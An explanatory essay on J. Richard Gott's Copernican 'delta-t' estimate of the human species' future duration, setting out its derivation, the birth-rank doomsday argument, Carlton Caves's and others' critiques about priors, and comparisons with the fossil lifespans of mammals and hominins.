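# J. Richard Gott III's Copernican estimate of how long the human species will last

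## How Gott gets from 200,000 years to a range of 5,100 to 7.8 million

In May 1993, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published "Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects" in Nature. In it he used only the human species' age so far to estimate how much longer it will last. He took that age to be about 200,000 years and concluded, with 95% confidence, that humans will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million. He assumed only that we are not looking at human history from a special moment within it, and used no information about wars, asteroids or epidemics.

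### The Berlin Wall

The idea is much older than the paper. In the summer of 1969, between Harvard and graduate study at Princeton, Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He knew little about East-West relations, as he recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997), an article for New Scientist, but he knew that his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history. He was there on holiday, not to see it go up or come down.

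So he pictured the Wall's whole lifetime cut into four equal quarters. A visitor who turns up at a random moment has a 50% chance of landing in the middle two. At the start of that middle stretch a quarter of the Wall's life has passed and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end of the stretch the proportions are reversed, and the future is a third as long as the past. For a wall eight years old, that means between 2⅔ and 24 more years. Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance of the Wall ending within that range, and in November 1989, twenty years later, it did. (One hit on an even-odds bet is thin evidence for a method, but it was enough to make him write up the logic.)

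The premise about his visit is a version of the Copernican principle, the assumption that one's location is unlikely to be special. Gott's example from astronomy is Edwin Hubble's observation that about the same number of galaxies are receding from the Earth in every direction. Scientists concluded that the universe must look that way from every galaxy, not that ours sits at the exact centre of a great explosion. Gott thinks the principle works because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one. He applies the same reasoning to time, assuming that the moment at which you observe something is not special within its history.

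### From the middle 95% to a range of years

For the Nature paper Gott replaced the 50% of the Berlin Wall with 95%, the usual scientific standard for a prediction. He calls the inference the delta-t argument. It involves a thing's present age, its future duration, and its total duration, which is the sum of the two. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, sets out the steps roughly like this:

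1. If you observe the thing at a random moment, the fraction of its total duration that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. There is therefore a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95%, outside the first 2.5% and the last 2.5%. Since 2.5% is 1/40, the fraction already past lies between 1/40 and 39/40.
3. If 1/40 has passed, 39/40 remains, and the future duration is 39 times the present age.
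4. If 39/40 has passed, 1/40 remains, and the future duration is 1/39 of the present age.

The 95% interval for the future duration therefore runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 divided by 39 is 5,128, which Gott rounds to 5,100, and 200,000 times 39 is 7.8 million. Adding the 200,000 years already past gives a total duration of between about 205,000 and 8 million years. Gott finds this range in line with the durations of other hominids and mammals.

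Gott's argument can be made at any confidence level, not just 95%. The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the argument, gives the general form in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). For a confidence level f, the future duration lies between (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the present age. For f = 0.5, the multipliers are 1/3 and 3, which Gott used for the Berlin Wall. For f = 0.95, they are 1/39 and 39.

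A one-sided version is more useful, because it gives the chance of lasting any particular length of time. Suppose you want the chance that a thing will last at least Y times its present age again. That happens exactly when the fraction already past is no more than 1/(1 + Y), and a fraction that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + Y) of doing so. This is Gott's rule:

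P(future duration ≥ Y × present age) = 1/(1 + Y)

With Y = 1 the answer is one half, so a thing has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. For a species 200,000 years old the rule gives these figures:

| Quantity | Value under Gott's rule |
|---|---|
| Median future duration | 200,000 years |
| 50% range | about 67,000 to 600,000 years |
| 95% interval | 5,128 to 7.8 million years |
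| Chance of extinction within 100 years | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance of extinction within 1,000 years | about 0.5% |
| Chance of extinction within 10,000 years | about 5% |
| Chance of lasting another million years | about 17% |

The short-term figures come from the extinction rate, which is the probability per year that a surviving species dies out. Under Gott's rule, this rate is one divided by the species' present age, so for humans it is now 1 in 200,000 per year. The rate falls as the species gets older, which is why the chance of lasting another million years is as high as one in six.

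Critics object to using the rule once the age is known. They argue that the calculation should then include a prior, which is the set of probabilities one gives to possible total durations before taking the present age into account.

### What the 95% covers

Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the interval leaves a 2.5% probability at each end. Under Gott's rule, humans therefore have a 1 in 40 chance of dying out within 5,100 years and a 1 in 40 chance of lasting more than another 7.8 million years.

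Shorter durations within the interval are more likely than longer ones. Under Gott's rule, humans have a 50% chance of lasting less than another 200,000 years, which is very close to the bottom of the range, and about a 5% chance of reaching its midpoint of 3.9 million. The upper limit of 7.8 million years should not be quoted as his forecast, because humans have only a 2.5% chance of passing it. The probability of very long survival shrinks so slowly that the mean future duration is infinite, so the median of 200,000 years is the natural choice for a single number.

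The 95% is best understood as the method's success rate. If many people applied the formula to many different things, each observed at a random moment in its life, about 95% of their predictions would be right. The formula includes no information about the dangers humans face. The same calculation in 1900, before nuclear weapons, would have given practically the same answer, because the species was only a century younger. The 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction within a hundred years also comes from the species' age alone, if you know nothing else, and is not an assessment of this particular century.

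### Where Gott would not use it

Gott's standard exception is a wedding. Guests cannot use the formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because they were invited to see a special moment, its beginning. The formula can be used for a couple already married on the day his paper came out, and Gott picks Prince Charles and Princess Diana. They had then been married for 11.8 years and divorced 3.26 years later, which is well within a factor of 39 of 11.8. He also rules out the universe itself, since intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and so see only part of its history.

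The other main limit concerns things whose lifespans people have recorded. Gott expects actuarial data (records of how long similar things lasted) to give better predictions for these, and he uses Bill Clinton as an example. Clinton had been president for 127 days when the Nature paper appeared. The age-only formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms served by earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the odds of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days, so all three predictions were correct, the last by one day. Gott compares them to telescopes of different sharpness. If a sharper telescope places an X-ray source inside a smaller box, the larger box from the first telescope was still right.

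Sometimes better information makes the present age irrelevant. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland cite Gott's own example of a radioactive particle. If you know its decay rate, you can calculate its odds of surviving any further length of time, regardless of how long it has already lasted.

The human estimate is therefore conditional. In the 1993 paper, Gott called it arguably the best we can make, "short of having actual data on the longevities of other intelligent species". Nobody has such data, so by his own standard the human species is a fair case for the formula. But he has not always kept to that standard. Monton and Kierland point out that he also invites readers to forecast their current relationships, even though everyone has some idea of how long relationships tend to last. Caves notes that Gott has applied the formula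 to Christianity, Microsoft, General Motors and the New York Stock Exchange, among other things, and concludes that Gott's cautions have not limited his use of it much.

### The birth-rank doomsday argument

People often call Gott's estimate "the doomsday argument", a name it shares with a different argument by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Gott developed his own version independently. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes the two as "Gott's Line" and "Leslie's Wedge" in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*.

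Carter and Leslie start from your place in the order of all human births. Bostrom (2002) gives a worked example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, in which either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Suppose that on ordinary evidence you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. You then consider that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you are equally likely to have any place in the birth order, the chance of having that exact one is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is, a thousand times less. This multiplies the odds on the smaller total by a thousand, from 1:19 to 1000:19, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98%.

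The 5% was an assumed prior, and you can start from a different one. The birth-rank argument moves any prior towards earlier extinction, though a person who was extremely confident of a long human future may still be fairly confident afterwards.

Monton and Kierland stress that Gott's calculation does not allow for a personal prior. Everyone who accepts his reasoning and the figure of 200,000 years gets the same range of 5,100 to 7.8 million, whatever they believed before. A pessimist who had given humans almost no chance of lasting another million years would therefore have to raise that chance to one in six.

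### A random moment or a random person

Gott writes in his abstract that he assumes only that "you are a random intelligent observer". But to calculate the range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years, he assumes that now is a random moment in the history of the species. The two assumptions would be equivalent if the number of people had stayed roughly constant. It has grown enormously, so a person picked at random from everyone born so far is likely to come from late in those 200,000 years.

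When Gott writes about other questions, he himself treats the reader as a random person, and on that assumption the present is not a random moment. In the New Scientist article he argues that you should expect to live in a century with a high population, because that is when most people are born. He also puts the chance of humans colonising the whole Galaxy at about one in a billion, because if they did, you would be among the first billionth of all humans.

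Bostrom concludes that anyone applying the delta-t argument to humans must measure time on a "population clock", which advances by one unit at each birth. He puts the number of people born so far at 60 billion. The multipliers of 1/39 and 39 then give a 95% interval of about 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births.

To turn births into years you need a birth rate. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (2018) has a world population of 7.536 billion in 2017 and 19 births per 1,000 people, which makes about 143 million births a year. Bostrom's 60 billion is also on the low side of more recent estimates. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* arrives at slightly more than 93 billion by its own method and reports a figure of 117 billion that demographers published in 2022. Holding births at the 2017 level, Gott's rule gives the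 following:

| | Random moment (200,000 years) | Random person (60 billion births) | Random person (117 billion births) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 5,128 to 7.8 million years | 11 to 16,300 years | 21 to 31,900 years |
| Median future duration | 200,000 years | 420 years | 820 years |
| Extinction within 100 years | 0.05% | 19% | 11% |
| Extinction within 1,000 years | 0.5% | 70% | 55% |

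This seemingly small change of wording lowers the median by a factor of several hundred and raises the chance of extinction within a century from remote to roughly one in five or one in nine. The chance that humans survive past Gott's lower limit of 5,128 years falls from 97.5% in the random-moment version to between 8% and 14%.

The gap arises because far more people are born each year now than in the past. Sixty billion births over 200,000 years is an average of 300,000 a year, and the world now has that many in less than a day. At the present rate, another sixty billion births would take about four centuries.

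The years in the two right-hand columns depend on the annual number of births staying at its present level. Bostrom gets a similar result, a 75% chance of extinction within 1,200 years, by assuming that the population levels out at 12 billion and life expectancy is 80 years. If the population fell drastically, or people lived far longer, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years. But for the random-person median to match Gott's 200,000 years, future births would have to average 300,000 a year, about 1/500 of the present number.

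## Whether a known age can predict how much time is left

In the summer of 1999, Carlton Caves read a New Yorker article about Gott's method. It astonished him, and he set out to find the flaw. He concluded, in papers of 2000 and 2008, that Gott's rule holds for something you find in progress without knowing how old it is, but that once you know the age, as Gott does in all his forecasts, you can't use the Copernican principle to predict how much time is left.

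### Caves's objection

Caves imagines that you knock at the wrong house and walk in on a woman's 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a 95% chance of living between 1.28 and 1,950 more years, a range so wide that it sounds harmless. It also gives her a 1 in 2 chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150, odds that nobody who knows roughly how long people live would accept.

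In his most extreme example, terrorists lock you in a room with a timer set to release poison gas after 30 minutes. If you wake up to the ticking and can't see the dial, every way of dividing the 30 minutes into past and future is equally likely, and Gott's rule holds. If the dial shows that 20 minutes have passed, you have 10 minutes left, but Gott's rule would still give you an even chance of at least 20 more.

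Caves thinks you should use a known age to update your prior probabilities for the total duration. You rule out every total duration shorter than the present age, then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose you believe that 10% of restaurants last at least 20 years and 1% last at least 40. A restaurant that is now 20 years old then has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 40. If you had believed that 5% last at least 40 years, your prior would give a chance of 1 in 2, which is also Gott's answer.

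Caves works through the case of the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993. He compares Gott's rule with two other assumptions about the risk of closing:

| Chance of publishing for at least | Gott's rule | Risk falls slowly with age | Constant risk of 1 in 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| another 123 years | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| another 492 years | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| another 1,107 years | 10% | 0.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

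He doesn't defend the figures in the last two columns. He chose 60 years as roughly a human lifetime because the people who run and read a journal change over about that time, and he thinks a forecast should take such time scales into account.

### Plays, leaders and dogs

Gott responds to doubts about the rule by saying that it passes tests. On the day his *Nature* paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway, and Gott called each theatre to find out how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the 95% interval, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days when the paper came out and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

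He also checked the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. By July 2003 the formula had been right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case still open. That is a success rate of 94.55% among the decided cases, assuming nobody stays in office past the age of 100.

These results are very close to the advertised 95%, but they don't answer Caves's objection, because both samples mix young cases with old ones. Suppose everyone lived to exactly 80 and ages were evenly spread. Half of all people would be under 40, so Gott's rule would correctly predict that half will live to twice their present age. The 95% interval would fail only for people under 2 or over 78, who make up 5% of the total. Yet no individual would have a 50% chance of doubling their age, because anyone under 40 would be certain to do it and anyone over 40 would be certain not to. The rule underestimates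 the chance for the young and overestimates it for the old, and these errors cancel over the whole sample.

Gott reports a similar pattern for real people. He calculates that the 95% interval works for 96% of people alive in 1993, but less well for the very young and the very old.

Caves wanted a test using known ages that would not take a lifetime to settle, so he asked people in his physics department about their pets. He got a list of 24 dogs, six of them over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 from the six bets and had only an 11% chance of losing money overall.

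Gott turned Caves down, saying "I don't do bets", according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He maintained that the formula would work for a dog picked at random from the 24, and later wrote that the oldest dogs in a sample are "special by definition". In 2008 Caves contacted the owners and found that all six dogs had died, so Gott would have lost $6,000. Under Gott's rule, the chance of losing all six bets was 1 in 64.

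Gott is right that the rule should do well on the whole list of dogs, but that success doesn't support his forecasts for single things of known age, including *Homo sapiens*. His best reply is that we know ten is old for a dog but don't know whether 200,000 years is old or young for an intelligent species, so we can't say in which direction the rule errs, if it errs at all.

Sober also objects that the tests are too easy to pass because a 95% interval is so wide. He compares them to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. The rule also makes sharper predictions, such as that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years will last more than another 1,950 years. Sober bets that the true fraction is far lower.

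### The prior behind the rule

Gott's original paper didn't mention priors. They came into the argument in 1994, when Nature published a letter from P. Buch, who pointed out that an unknown duration needs a prior before anyone can calculate its probability from an observed age. As Caves recounts the exchange, Buch also showed which prior would produce Gott's rule, and Gott adopted the derivation. It has three steps:

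1. Start with a prior for the total duration T.
2. Ask how probable the observed age would be for each value of T. If you arrive at a random moment while the thing exists, each year of its life is equally likely, so the chance of arriving in any particular year is 1/T. You would have a 1 in 10 chance of catching a ten-year wall in its ninth year, and a 1 in 100 chance of catching a hundred-year wall in its ninth year.
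3. Multiply the prior by 1/T and strike out the durations shorter than the present age.

If the prior is proportional to 1/T, the result is proportional to 1/T², which gives Gott's rule exactly. This is called the Jeffreys prior, after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. People use it when they have no idea of the time scale, because it gives the same probability to a total duration between 1 and 10 years as to one between 10 and 100 years, or between 1 million and 10 million years.

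Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the probabilities in the Jeffreys prior don't add up to a finite total. Buch thought this made Gott's rule unreasonable. Gott replied that the total is finite once you include the present age, and Caves thinks Gott was right about that.

Caves himself objects to the second step, which assumes that you find the thing in progress. If you visit at a random time, a wall that lasts a hundred years is ten times as likely to be standing as a wall that lasts ten. Finding a wall there at all is therefore evidence that it is long-lasting, so you have to multiply your prior by T. This cancels the 1/T from the second step and leaves your original prior, with the durations that the wall has already exceeded ruled out.

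On this analysis, Gott's rule requires a prior of 1/T² for the total duration T of everything that ever starts. With that prior, half of the things that reach any given age go on to double it, and a tenth reach ten times it. The chance of finding something in progress is proportional to T, so the prior for things found in progress is 1/T, which is the Jeffreys prior. Gott and Caves agree that the rule works if the total durations of things found in progress follow this prior, but they disagree about when anyone is entitled to assume that they do.

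### The tram problem

Gott defends his assumption with a puzzle from Jeffreys. A traveller changes trains in a town he knows nothing about, and the first tram he sees is number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, how many does the town have? Using his prior, Jeffreys concluded that there is a 50% chance of 200 or more and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. The Copernican principle gives the same answers, since the traveller has a 50% chance of seeing a tram numbered in the first half.

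Applied to the tram example, Caves's objection is that your hometown probably has more trams than a town picked at random, because more people come from big towns than from small ones. Allowing for this should cancel the effect of seeing a low number on a tram. Gott accepts this if you know how town sizes are distributed. But if you don't know the typical size of a town, he argues, learning that your own is probably bigger than typical doesn't help. He claims only that he doesn't know the typical scale of towns or species, not that they don't have one.

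The disagreement is about how to treat that unknown scale. Gott gives it a Jeffreys prior and does not change this prior when he learns that he is in his hometown. Caves's reasoning requires the prior for the scale to change too. If walls typically stood for a week, you would be unlikely to find one standing, so finding one is evidence that walls typically last longer than that. Once you add this step, the cancellation returns. A Jeffreys prior over all walls then gives no forecast, because the probabilities of the remaining durations do not add up to a finite total.

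Caves's argument applies better to walls than to the human species. Gott could have gone to Berlin in 1950 and found no wall, but no human could have looked for humans before there were any. Bostrom argues that Gott's method is legitimate only when the period in which you could have made your observation grows and shrinks with the lifetime of the thing you observe. Our species seems to meet that condition, at least if only humans count as possible observers. The cancellation would return if the fact that you exist should make you favour a longer-lasting species, but whether it should is still disputed.

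Even if there is no cancellation, Gott still needs the Jeffreys prior. He argues that we have no record of how long intelligent species last, so any other prior would be speculation. Caves replies that a species survives by adapting to its environment, and that no universal statistical rule can describe this. The lifespans of other mammal species are one obvious source for a different prior.

Few people are as ignorant as the Jeffreys prior requires. It makes a species as likely to last between 1 and 10 trillion years as between 1 and 10 million, although the Sun will not last even 1 trillion years. This has little effect on the forecast, because ruling out total durations above 5 billion years would remove only 0.004% of the probability that Gott's rule assigns to the human species. Information about durations closer to 200,000 years, such as a typical species lifespan of a million or two,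 would change the forecast far more.

### A default when data are lacking

Monton and Kierland defend Gott with a story about visiting a park full of geysers when you know nothing about how long geysers erupt. A sign by one geyser shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a sign by another shows 10 years. You wouldn't be surprised if the first one stopped while you watched, but you would be if the second one did, because you would have arrived just in time to see the end of a decade-long eruption. So it seems reasonable to expect the older geyser to keep erupting longer.

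The intuition that the older geyser will last longer supports a weaker claim than Gott's rule. Suppose you think that half of all geysers erupt for an hour and half for a century. A geyser that has been erupting for 10 years must be one of the long ones, while one that has been erupting for 10 minutes could be either. Caves's method, which rules out durations shorter than the current age, therefore also predicts a longer future for the older geyser, but it doesn't give Gott's exact probability of 1/(1 + Y).

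Monton and Kierland accept that the exact odds depend on the prior. For adult humans, for instance, they would expect a shorter future the older the person is. They use Gott's rule as a default when nobody knows how long things of that kind tend to last. In reply to Caves, they argue that Gott does not have to apply his prior to everything that ever starts. He can apply it to things that exist now, and the prior then already allows for the fact that long-lasting things are easier to find.

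Monton had earlier argued against Gott. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), he and Roush claimed that Gott illegitimately assumes that the human race won't last forever, that some versions of his argument conflict with the standard Bayesian way of updating beliefs, and that the argument is self-refuting. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's web page saying that he now thought Gott was "mostly right", provided there is no other information.

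Sober would not use a default. He says that if you have no data, you should get some. Monton and Kierland find this unhelpful, since Gott already agrees that data should override his formula, and you may need an estimate before any data arrive. They think Sober would have to be equally unsurprised to see either geyser stop. They concede that this position is consistent but say it is hard to maintain in practice.

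Sober thinks we have data to draw on for the human species, since biologists know a good deal about how long other species have lasted. He also cites work by Leigh Van Valen suggesting that, within a given taxonomic group, the risk of extinction for a genus or family doesn't depend on how long it has existed. If the same is true of species, we can't use our 200,000 years of survival to predict how many more to expect. Gott's rule, by contrast, implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones. Sober admits that Van Valen studied genera and families, not species, so the evidence is indirect.

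### Later replies

Pisaturo (2009), in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, calls Gott's arguments flawed but finds one of his conclusions plausible, and shows that that conclusion is equivalent to Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has happened on each of n occasions, the chance that it also happens on each of the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Counting each year as one occasion, a species that has survived 200,000 years has a 200,001/400,001 chance of surviving another 200,000, or almost exactly one half.

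Laplace's formula also needs a prior, and the one it uses treats every yearly chance of survival from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For long durations, this amounts to the 1/T² prior that Caves identified. That assumption is strange for a species, because it gives a new one an even chance of facing a yearly extinction risk above 50%.

Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, objects to using any single prior to represent ignorance. He would use a whole set of them, in which durations of T have a probability proportional to 1/T^γ for every γ above 1, and accept only the predictions on which the whole set agrees. If you update each prior in Caves's way, the total duration has a 95% chance of being less than 20 times the present age when γ is 2, which is Gott's case. When γ is 1.5 the limit is 400 times the age, and when γ is 1.1 it is about 10 trillion times. There is no upper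 limit on which they all agree, so Gott's argument yields no prediction. (Benétreau-Dupin's own calculation keeps the factor of 1/T that Caves cancels. With that factor, none of these priors gives a limit above 20 times the age, so his conclusion needs either Caves's updating or a different set of priors.)

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) still defend the factor. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, they keep it in the birth-rank argument, where it is 1/N for a total of N humans. They are answering Radford Neal, who drops the factor and rules out only totals smaller than your own place in the birth order, much as Caves rules out durations. Neal's side objects that the factor would mislead some people, such as the last survivor of a catastrophe, who would have to favour a small past population. Brewer and his colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads a few unlucky observers,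 and that the factor is modest enough for good evidence to outweigh it.

Brewer and colleagues say that Gott's reasoning gives effectively the same result as most Bayesian analyses, which is that the total number of people who will ever be born is probably not a huge multiple of the number born so far. Because this result is about the number of people, their argument supports the random-person version of Gott's estimate but doesn't establish his range in years.

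## How the estimate compares with the lifespans of other species

In the 1993 paper, Gott compared his range for the total duration of *Homo sapiens*, 205,000 to 8 million years, with the fossil record. He put the lifespan of most species at 1 to 11 million years and the mammal average at 2 million. Among our close relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted 1.4 million years and the Neanderthals about 200,000. From this "order-of-magnitude coincidence" between his range and the lifespans of other species, he concluded that we shouldn't expect intelligence to make our species last vastly longer than others.

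By 1997, Gott put the lifespan of *H. erectus* at 1.6 million years and that of the Neanderthals at 300,000, and he had added *Tyrannosaurus rex* at 2.5 million. The new Neanderthal figure fits his estimate better, because the earlier figure of 200,000 years falls just below the bottom of his range.

In an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, Gott said that we are smarter than other species but haven't been around much longer than a species typically lasts. If we stay on Earth, he added, we face pretty much the same risks as they do. (By his own figures, we have been around for only a tenth as long as the average mammal species lasts.)

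A short past doesn't rule out a long future, so Gott's conclusion about intelligence also depends on the Copernican principle. If intelligence let a species last a billion years, a random moment in its history would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling in the first 200,000 years. For a species that lasts 2 million years, the chance is 1 in 10. Our young age is therefore some evidence against a billion-year future. But this reasoning uses the same 1/T factor that Caves says should cancel, so anyone who rejects Gott's rule for that reason will also reject this argument.

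### An estimate from mammal data

Gott also made a separate estimate that ignores the age of our species and assumes only that we are a typical mammal. Gott gives mammal species an exponential distribution of lifespans with a mean of 2 million years. This means that a species has the same chance of dying out every year, 1 in 2 million, however old it is. The chance of lasting at least another t years is e^(−t/2,000,000), and the 95% interval follows from that:

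1. The chance of survival falls to 97.5% after 0.0253 times the mean, or about 50,000 years. This is the lower limit.
2. It falls to 2.5% after 3.69 times the mean, or about 7.4 million years. This is the upper limit.

Our present age doesn't affect the result because the risk of extinction never changes. The chance that a species of age a lasts another t years is the chance of reaching a + t divided by the chance of reaching a. With an exponential distribution, the a cancels and leaves e^(−t/2,000,000). A mammal species that appeared last century therefore has the same chance of lasting another t years as one that appeared 5 million years ago.

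If the yearly risk of extinction stays at 1 in a million, a species of any age can expect another million years on average. Subtracting its age from a typical lifespan of 1 million years would instead give a 200,000-year-old species 800,000 more years. The philosopher Toby Ord invites this subtraction in his book *The Precipice* when he compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old with a life of eighty years. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years*, questions the comparison because species don't seem to age as people do.

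The assumption of constant risk has reasonable support. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites studies in which it fits the fossil lifespans of a wide variety of groups well.

Gott and Caves would do this calculation the same way. Starting from the mammal distribution and ruling out lifespans shorter than our present age, as Caves recommends, gives Gott's range of 50,000 to 7.4 million years. Caves objects only to a rule that leaves out such data, not to asking whether humans will outlast other species. Gott uses the mammal figures just as a comparison, since they don't cover other intelligent species.

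### Why the upper limits agree

Gott calls the similarity between his two estimates "sobering", but they are similar only at the top:

| | Gott's rule | Average mammal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 5,128 to 7.8 million years | about 50,000 to 7.4 million years |
| Median future duration | 200,000 years | 1.4 million years |
| Extinction rate now | 1 in 200,000 per year | 1 in 2 million per year |
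| Chance of extinction within 10,000 years | about 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of lasting another million years | 17% | 61% |

The lower limits differ tenfold because the present extinction rates differ tenfold. When the yearly risk is ten times as high, the chance of extinction reaches 2.5% in a tenth of the time.

Under Gott's rule, though, the risk falls as the species ages. It would equal the mammal rate when humans were 2 million years old and keep falling after that. The lower risk later makes up for the higher risk at the start, and by about 7.2 million years from now, the two methods give the same chance that humans still exist, a little under 3%. The upper limits are close together because each is the time at which that chance reaches 2.5%.

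The two upper limits agree only because our age is about a tenth of the average mammal species' lifespan. Gott's upper limit is 39 times the present age and the mammal limit is 3.69 times the average lifespan, so they match exactly for a species 189,000 years old. If humans were 2 million years old, the lower limits would agree instead, at about 51,000 years, and Gott's upper limit would be 78 million years, more than ten times the mammal limit.

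The range for our total duration is also easy to match. Its top is 39 times its bottom, and if mammal lifespans follow Gott's exponential distribution, 88% of them fall inside it. The rule would give a range that includes the mammal average of 2 million years whether our species was 60,000 or 1.9 million years old. For a clear mismatch, we would have to be much younger or much older. If humans had appeared 5,000 years ago, for example, the rule would give a total of at most 200,000 years.

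Our species' age is unremarkable for a mammal. In the exponential model, about one in ten of the mammal species alive at any moment is younger than 200,000 years. But this comparison with other mammals doesn't independently confirm Gott's rule, which gives us much worse odds of surviving the next million years than the average mammal species has.

### Newer figures for other species

Gott's average of 2 million years is towards the upper end of published fossil estimates for mammals. The biologist Edward O. Wilson (2016), in *The Mammalian Life Span*, puts the average as low as half a million. A table by the palaeontologist David Raup, reproduced in *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* (2012), gives 1 million for mammals in general and 1 to 2 million for those of the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years. *Parting ways* (2026), a paper on when the human and chimpanzee lineages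 split, uses 1.6 to 2.3 million for Cenozoic mammals. Marshall (2019), in *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*, gives an average of 2.3 million for North America, based on more than 3,000 fossil species.

Both limits of the mammal estimate change in proportion to the average:

| Average mammal lifespan | 95% interval for future duration |
|---|---|
| 0.5 million years | 13,000 to 1.8 million years |
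| 1 million years | 25,000 to 3.7 million years |
| 2 million years (Gott) | 51,000 to 7.4 million years |
| 2.3 million years | 58,000 to 8.5 million years |

If the average species lasts 1 million years or less, the upper limits no longer nearly agree. Some estimates of the average are higher. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rate of 0.023 extinctions per million species-years, estimated from family trees of living mammals based on molecular data. That rate would make the average lifespan more than 40 million years, but other researchers have criticised the method.

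Humans may also be unusual mammals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our large population, wide range and varied diet should all lower our extinction risk, while large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk. Other hominins, our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, did not last as long as the average mammal species. Their median span in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for sampling bias. If hominin lifespans are also exponentially distributed, a median of 970,000 years implies a mean of 1.4 million and a 95% interval of 35,000 to 5.2 million more years for humans. However, our ancestors probably helped wipe out some of these species, and we face no such rival now.

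*H. erectus* lasted longer than either of Gott's figures. *Origin of our own species pushed back by half a million years* (Davis, 2025), an article for London's Natural History Museum, gives the conventional date for its appearance in Africa as about 2 million years ago. Its last known fossils come from a bone bed at Ngandong in Java, which Rizal, Westaway and Zaim (2019) redated in *Last appearance of Homo erectus at Ngandong, Java, 117,000–108,000 years ago*. The species therefore lasted about 1.9 million years.

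According to the conventional view that Davis describes, Neanderthals had appeared in Europe by 400,000 years ago. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so they lasted roughly 360,000 years, a little longer than Gott's later figure. They lasted considerably longer if you count from when their lineage separated from ours, and the age of our own species also depends on which starting point you choose.

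### When the human species began

In the 1993 paper, Gott invited readers to use a better age for *Homo sapiens* if they had one. His figure of 200,000 years still matches fossils from Ethiopia that are about 195,000 years old. But researchers have since dated fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco to about 300,000 years ago, and many now treat these as the earliest members of our species, although their braincases have some primitive features. With an age of 300,000 years, Gott's rule gives our species between 7,700 and 11.7 million more years.

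You could also count our species' age from when our lineage separated from that of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group known mainly from Asia. Genetic evidence puts this at 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. In 2025, a team that included the museum's Chris Stringer argued for a much earlier date. They reconstructed a distorted skull from Yunxian in central China and concluded that it belonged to *Homo longi*, a group that probably includes the Denisovans. They took the skull to be about a million years old, so the split had to be older than that. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they put the last common ancestor of modern humans and Denisovans at about 1.32 million years ago.

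That date now looks doubtful. It relies on a family tree that places Denisovans closer to us than to Neanderthals. In The Washington Post's *New look at ancient skull challenges timeline of human evolution*, the Cambridge scientist Lahr objects that the best genetic evidence supports the opposite. Then Tu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The oldest in situ Homo erectus crania in eastern Asia*, dated the Yunxian site to about 1.77 million years ago and classed the skulls as *H. erectus*. If they are right, the 2025 team used the wrong age to calibrate their tree, and the skulls are weak evidence of when our lineage began.

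Other new fossils fit the genetic dates. In *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) describe jaws, teeth and vertebrae from a cave in Casablanca that are about 773,000 years old. They place these fossils close to the split between the African and Eurasian lineages, but classify them as probably a late form of *H. erectus*. They still treat the Jebel Irhoud fossils as the earliest *H. sapiens*.

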